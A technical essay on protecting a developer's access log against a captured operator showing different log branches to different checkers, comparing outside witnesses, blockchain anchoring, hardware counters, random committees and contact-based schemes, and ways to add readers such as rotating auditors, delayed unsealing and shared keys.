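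One more signature adds little protection. Sigsum (2022) explains that a cosignature shows only that the log has not presented a split view to that witness, so a split view could still exist. The gate needs several witnesses that the developer can't control together.

### A gate with two rules

With outside witnesses, the gate can apply two signing rules at once. Suppose it requires signatures from any two of R, A and B, and also from any five of seven outside witnesses. To get two branches past the gate, the operator has to satisfy both rules on each branch. One captured checker is enough for the first rule, but the second requires three captured witnesses. If only two are captured, they can sign both branches, but the five honest witnesses each sign only one, so the weaker branch gets at most four signatures.

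The two-part rule costs almost nothing in lost working time if each signer is available 99 percent of the time and outages are unrelated.

| Gate's rule | Captures needed for a split view | Hours shut in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of R, A and B | 1 of the three | 2.6 |
| All of R, A and B | All three | 260 |
| 2 of R, A and B, plus 5 of 7 outside witnesses | 1 of the three and 3 outside witnesses | 2.9 |

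Outside witnesses help most when R and A are both captured. R and A can satisfy the first rule without B, so without outside witnesses the operator could show B a doctored log. With them, B can require five outside signatures on every head it reads. The honest outside witnesses that signed root 46 for the gate will refuse to sign root 97 for B, so B either reads the true entry 2 or receives no valid head. B can also ask any of the seven for the newest head that witness has signed, which makes it harder for the operator to freeze B's view.

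A hostile outside witness can do little harm, because it can't read the log or frame the operator, and the gate stays open even if two of the seven refuse to sign. The developer could therefore accept a competitor or a foreign regulator as a witness. But the seven need different owners, suppliers and governments, because a single cause that captured all of them would defeat the second rule.

Web certificates may create more such witnesses. Under the IETF's draft *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a certificate issuer would first add each certificate to its own log and sign the new head. It would then submit the log to outside cosigners, which check that the log only grows. The finished certificate would contain the entry, an inclusion proof and the cosignatures, and a browser would accept it only with signatures from cosigners it trusts. The gate follows the same order of log, cosign and use. Some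 cosigners would also mirror the log's contents, but the developer would have to decline that service for its own log.

The draft comes from engineers at Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys. The July 2026 revision on the IETF's site was still a work in progress, so it's too early to rely on these cosigners. The size of quantum-resistant signatures, one of the problems the draft raises, hardly matters for an access log. A signature under one such scheme takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common scheme today. With a thousand sessions a day and ten signatures for each, they would take up about 24 megabytes a day.

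### Publishing the heads

The operator could also publish its heads where anyone can find them. Cutter and Hurst suggest this for WhatsApp's key directory in *Global Consistency for AKD*. The root of the directory's Nth version would go into a second log at position N, and ArmoredWitness devices would countersign that log's heads. The user's app would check the company's signature on the root, the countersignatures on the second log's head, and an inclusion proof that the root is at position N.

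The numbering is essential. Without it, the operator could place heads anywhere in the second log, so it could publish both root 46 and root 97, prove one to the gate and the other to B, and go undetected unless someone read the whole list. The developer's log signs a head for every entry, so position 2 can hold only one of these roots, and the gate and B would both check that position.

This moves the problem to the second log, which the operator might also fork. But the second log contains only heads, so anyone may copy it and compare copies. Its safety depends on its witnesses and on readers checking it, and the approach requires running one more small log.

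A blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement, can take the place of the second log. Anyone can read or write to a public blockchain without permission. Brorsson and colleagues cite Catena, a 2017 design by Tomescu and Devadas that puts each head into a Bitcoin transaction that spends an output of the transaction before it. The Bitcoin network accepts only one transaction that spends a given output, so the chain of heads cannot branch.

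Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, apply the idea to records of what AI agents do. Their recorder works in four steps:

1. It hashes each action into a chain and groups the actions into batches, here of 100.
2. It computes a Merkle root for the batch and hashes it together with the previous batch's result.
3. It sends the new 32-byte result, with a pointer to the previous one, to a small program on the blockchain, which stores them with the batch number, the sender's address and the time.
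4. A verifier who holds a record and its proof recomputes the result and compares it with the one on the chain.

If the same sender posts two results for one batch number, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehavior. Bindschaedler and colleagues forked a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The verifier caught all ten forks when it had the anchored results and none without them, because each branch was internally consistent. The researchers used synthetic events and staged the forks themselves, so the test confirms that the mechanism works but provides little evidence about how it would perform against a determined operator.

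They measured the computing work for each anchor and projected that one would cost about $6.89 on Ethereum itself, or about a quarter of a cent on a layer-2 network, a cheaper chain that settles its accounts on Ethereum. Those figures assume an ether price of $2,500 and fixed fees, though the actual price and fees vary widely. The table extends them to a log that anchors at regular intervals. Its average wait assumes that the gate opens sessions only on anchored heads, and it excludes the chain's own delay.

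| Interval | Anchors in a year | Average wait for a session | Yearly cost on Ethereum | Yearly cost on a layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 525,600 | 30 seconds | $3.6 million | $1,206 |
| 10 minutes | 52,560 | 5 minutes | $362,000 | $121 |
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 30 minutes | $60,300 | $20 |
| 1 day | 365 | 12 hours | $2,500 | 84 cents |

Here too, the gate must accept only heads that are on the chain. Otherwise the developer can anchor the doctored branch for everyone else and give the gate the true one. The gate and B must also look for anchors from the same sender at the same program, or the developer can satisfy both by anchoring each branch under a separate address. The gate would have to verify the chain's own proofs, because everything it learns about the blockchain arrives over the developer's network. Many layer-2 networks also depend on one company to order transactions,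 and that company can cause further delays.

Brorsson and colleagues reject blockchains for messaging apps because they consider it unrealistic for ordinary users to run the necessary software, an objection that has little force when the users are one gate and three checkers. Bindschaedler and colleagues give a better reason for doubt. They say that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on auditors beforehand, and that public blockchains are worthwhile when disputing parties have no neutral party in common. The developer and its regulator can choose their witnesses in advance, so a daily anchor on a public chain would mainly protect them against an order that reaches all the named witnesses.

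### Counters that refuse to sign twice

A hardware device could also act as a witness. A2M and TrInc are two such devices, designed for groups of servers that can't trust one another. A2M keeps a list inside a tamper-resistant component and gives each new item the next number. TrInc keeps only a counter, which it ties to each message it signs. Neither device will sign two different messages for the same number.

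For the developer's log, the number would be the log's size. Once the device has signed root 46 for a log of two entries, it can't sign root 97 for a log of the same size, even if the developer's managers demand it.

A counter doesn't check consistency proofs, so it would sign root 46 for two entries and then root 98, from the doctored log, for three. The gate could hold the first head and B the second, even though the second doesn't extend the first. To catch this, B and the gate must demand a signed head for every size. B would then ask for the two-entry head, and the operator would have only root 46, which doesn't match the doctored log. Möller's signing tool for the TKey avoids the problem by requiring a consistency proof before it signs.

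This approach assumes that the manufacturer built the device honestly and that nobody can extract its key or reset its counter. The developer would have the device in its own building for years, which would give a well-funded attacker time to work on it. The checkers would also have to make sure that the gate and B rely on the same device, because two devices could each sign a different branch.

A broken device is a bigger problem than the price of the hardware. A spare that starts from its own counter would make a fork possible, but without a spare, a hardware failure stops the log. A replacement would need the same ceremony as a new witness key. A counter is therefore more useful as an additional signature alongside R, A and B than as a substitute for any of them.

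### Committees too large to bribe

Brorsson and colleagues try to make capture impractical by choosing witnesses at random from all the users of a messaging service. Their protocol, Consistency-or-Die, divides time into epochs with four phases. The operator collects new data in the first phase and sends every user a signed version of the log's state in the second.

The third phase selects the committee. Each user's phone combines its private key with a random public seed to compute a number and a proof that it did so correctly. If the number falls below a threshold, the user is on the committee for that epoch, and the phone signs the version it received. Nobody else can tell who has been selected until the signature arrives, so an attacker doesn't know whom to bribe. In the fourth phase, every phone downloads the signatures and counts them. If too few match its own version, it stops using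 the service.

An attacker could corrupt committee members just after they reveal themselves and make them sign a second version. To prevent this, members change their signing keys and erase the old ones before they send their signatures.

A phone should demand more signatures than a dishonest operator can collect for one branch of a split log, but no more than an honest operator can collect for the true version. Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom 600 million are honest and online, 200 million work for the attacker and 200 million are offline. A dishonest operator shows each half of the honest users a different branch, so 300 million honest users and all 200 million attackers can sign each one. With an honest operator, 600 million honest users can sign the true version. If each user has a one-in-a-million chance of selection, the totals are about 500 signatures for the dishonest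 operator and 600 for the honest one. Each total typically varies by more than 20 by chance, so no cutoff separates them reliably. With a one-in-100,000 chance of selection, the totals are about 5,000 and 6,000 and typically vary by only about 75, so a cutoff near 5,500 works much better.

Brorsson and colleagues calculated the best cutoffs for a billion users with 20 percent offline. An 80-bit level means the chance of failure is about one in 2⁸⁰.

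| Honest and online | Malicious | Signatures for 30-bit security | For 80-bit | For 256-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1% | 329 | 944 | 3,133 |
| 70% | 10% | 750 | 2,152 | 7,141 |
| 60% | 20% | 4,365 | 12,584 | 41,816 |

They estimate that an iPhone 12 would need about 80 seconds to check the largest of these committees and 24 seconds for the 80-bit version. The method stops working once there are half as many malicious users as honest ones.

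R, A and B reach that limit as soon as one of them is captured, because one is half of two. Hiding the committee doesn't help either, since the developer can approach all three. The statistics only work with a committee of hundreds or thousands, so a group of seven or even fifty outside witnesses should just sign every head. The fairness of the draw also depends on who gets a key. In *Fortress*, Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026) object that Consistency-or-Die needs an identity provider to stop an attacker from registering many fake users, which brings back a trusted outsider.

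### Using contacts that already exist

Fortress relies on people who already know one another, which in a messaging service means a user's contacts. In each epoch the operator sends every user a signed digest of its key directory. Each user's device signs the digest it received, and the operator passes the signed copy to that user's contacts and to their contacts. If two friends have different digests, they can prove that the operator forked the directory.

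The operator carries all these messages, so it could pretend that a user had a new phone, distribute a false key in that user's name and forge the signed digests. Fortress therefore accepts a new key only after more than half of the user's contacts have confirmed it. A user who really gets a new phone has to reach one contact outside the service, for example by scanning a code in person. If the operator is honest, this is the only outside contact needed, and Kucherenko and colleagues argue that no such system can work with less.

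Kucherenko and colleagues prove that, within a fixed number of epochs, either all honest users see the same version or one of them can prove the operator cheated. They also prove that malicious users can't frame an honest operator. The proof makes the strong assumptions that the network of contacts never changes, everyone is always online, nobody replaces a phone twice within five epochs, and the attacker compromises at most one user in any neighborhood. They call the result a first feasibility theorem and say that the protocol isn't ready to deploy.

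The proof doesn't cover the developer's three checkers. B's only contacts among them are R and A, and if both are captured, B's neighborhood contains two compromised members. R, A and B can also telephone each other, so they don't need to send messages through the operator.

Fortress requires a connected network, because a fork survives as long as nobody on one branch knows anybody on the other. This suggests where to find better connections. In the planned fork, only the people who use the gate could bring B a head from the true branch. The developer could pressure its own engineers not to, but embedded evaluators from outside organizations might also open sessions through the gate and take their heads to B.

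### What outsiders can learn from the heads

With more witnesses, more people see the log's heads. According to Mih, a head reveals only the log's size and the timing of its updates, but even that might be more than the developer wants to disclose. If the log goes from recording 40 sessions a day to 400, a competitor can guess that the company has a new model internally, and a burst at three in the morning suggests an emergency.

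The proofs can also reveal what an entry says. The one-number proof that B received for the executive's session was 42, the hash of entry 2. An outside witness with the same number could guess the entry's text, hash each guess and look for a match. If an entry contains only a name, a minute and a model version, then 5,000 employees, 1,440 minutes and 20 versions make 144 million possibilities for one day, which an ordinary computer can try within minutes. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to every entry before hashing it. The gate and the auditors see the random number with the rest of the entry, but a witness sees only the hash and can't guess the entry from it.

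To hide the number and timing of sessions, the operator can publish heads at fixed intervals and fill unused space with padding. Mih permits padding but doesn't define a scheme for it. For example, the operator could publish a head every ten minutes that always adds 25 entries. Witnesses would see the log grow by 3,600 entries a day whether the developer opened 50 sessions or 3,000. They would learn only the capacity, which the developer should set high enough that it rarely has to change.

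A session would wait five minutes on average for the next head, and longer if more than 25 people asked in the same ten minutes. Padding also adds work for the auditors, who have to open every padding entry because an unread one would be an obvious place to hide something. The gate should read the entry it receives and refuse to open a session on padding, so the operator can't disguise the executive's session as padding.

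### A log that nobody outside can read

Outsiders have little reason to watch a log whose entries they will never see, unlike the site owners who watch web-certificate logs. This matters less for cosigning, because software does the checking, and if it refuses to cosign, the gate stays shut even if no one notices.

After a refusal, somebody has to ask why a head was late or why the operator sent a conflicting one. Cloudflare's monitor recorded an error in its Raio log and alerted nobody, and a witness for a private log could fail in the same way. The operator can also delay an anchor on a blockchain if nobody is following the schedule. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the operator deposit money that anyone can claim by proving misconduct. A developer could put up a deposit that anyone could claim by showing two conflicting heads, which would give strangers a reason to look for them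 but would also give a thief a reason to steal the developer's signing key.

Witnesses also can't rule out a second log, as Mih acknowledges, even when the first is fully witnessed. The developer could register another log with the same outside witnesses under a different name and point the gate at it. Every cosignature on both logs would be genuine, and B would keep reading the first. Witnesses can help by publishing a list of all the logs they sign, so B can look for one it doesn't recognize. The stronger protection is to fix the log's name and public key in the gate, where R, A and B can inspect them.

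An honest witness can also sign for an entry that no honest auditor ever receives, so B has to recompute the root from every entry. With only entries 1, 3 and 4, B can't reach the root, 21. If the operator claims that entry 2 is under legal seal and supplies only its hash, B can combine that hash with the other three entries and reach 21. B then knows that those three entries are genuine and that exactly one is missing.

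Inclusion proofs for selected entries don't replace access to the full log. If the operator lets B look up 50 random entries out of a thousand, all 50 proofs can be valid while B has only a 5 percent chance of having seen the executive's session. B can't get the missing entries from the outside witnesses because, as Mih points out, they never held any. The chain can't supply them either. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that an anchor proves a record existed but doesn't make its contents available, so the contents are gone if the operator loses the only copy.

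### Ways to add readers

Enough independent witnesses can prevent the developer from showing different logs to different parties. But if R, A and B are all captured, nobody who can read the log would report problems in it, no matter how many witnesses confirm that everyone saw the same one. Only another reader can fix that, and three methods would add readers without publishing the log immediately.

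| Method | Who reads | When | What they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating auditors, drawn at random | A new pair from a vetted pool | Each quarter | Every entry so far |
| Delayed unsealing | The public | After a fixed period, perhaps two years | The fields chosen for release |
| Shared keys | Several public bodies acting together | On request, or after a random draw | Single entries |

Rotating the auditors forces the developer to capture a pool of people instead of one pair. Suppose ten people have clearance, the developer has captured six of them, and a public draw picks two each quarter. The chance that both are captured is 6/10 × 5/9, or one in three. If each new pair rereads the whole log, the chance that no honest auditor has seen a given session after four quarters is (1/3)⁴, or about 1.2 percent. With a permanent pair, it would stay at one in three. Without the rereading, no later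 auditor would check the entries that a captured pair approved.

R shouldn't run the draw, because R might be captured. Brorsson and colleagues need unpredictable seeds for their committees, and they suggest public sources of randomness or, to start the system, a hash of a current stock-market valuation. The same method would work here if everyone agreed on the date and the calculation in advance. The drawback is that as many as eight people a year would read entries that name the developer's most sensitive staff. The draw also works only if there are ten suitable people who don't all depend on the same few developers for work.

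Delayed unsealing adds the largest number of readers and the least speed. The designers of the *Agent Flight Recorder* have a key system that could support it, although they built it for a different purpose. Their recorder encrypts each event with its own key. A master secret generates a key for each batch, and the batch key generates a key for each event:

batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

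event key = HKDF(batch key, event number)

HKDF is a standard function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so an auditor with three event keys can open only those three events. The auditor checks that each decrypted text matches the hash in the log. Anyone who obtains a batch key can open the entire batch, which Bindschaedler and colleagues list as a weakness. This is convenient for delayed unsealing, though, because the developer could publish each month's key after two years and keep later months closed.

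If entries were published after two years, most of the models that were unreleased when logged would be public by then, but staff names might still make people targets. The operator can hash each field of an entry separately, with its own random number, so that it can release the model, purpose and approval while keeping the name sealed. A regulator who had stayed silent about an entry would know that the public would later read it. That might worry someone who expects a long career, but it wouldn't stop a plotter who expects to be in power before the two years are up.

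A developer with something to hide might also refuse to release the keys, or destroy the master secret. Several public bodies can prevent this by holding the keys jointly. The method splits a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them, in any combination, can rebuild it. For example, if the secret is 7, the developer could draw the line y = 7 + 5x and give three bodies one value each: 12 (at x = 1), 17 (at x = 2) and 22 (at x = 3). Any two bodies can work out that the line rises by 5 at each step and started at 7. One body alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through a single point can start anywhere. Real systems use the same idea with remainders after division by a very large number.

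For the access log, five bodies, which could include a court, the legislature's audit office and a privacy regulator, might each hold a share of each month's key. Any three could open an entry together. Two captured bodies couldn't leak anything, and two that lost their shares or refused to help couldn't block an investigation. The developer would create each month's key and hand out the shares before the month began, so that no session had to wait for them.

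The shared keys are used only when somebody asks to open an entry, and nobody may have a reason to ask if R, A and B all report a clean log. A public draw can pick entries to open anyway. If the five bodies open a random 1 percent of entries each month, they have a 1 percent chance of reading about a particular session and a 39 percent chance of reading about at least one of fifty. The draw also tests whether the developer handed out working key shares. If an entry won't open, or its text doesn't match the hash under a cosigned head, the developer will have to explain the failure to people it didn't choose.
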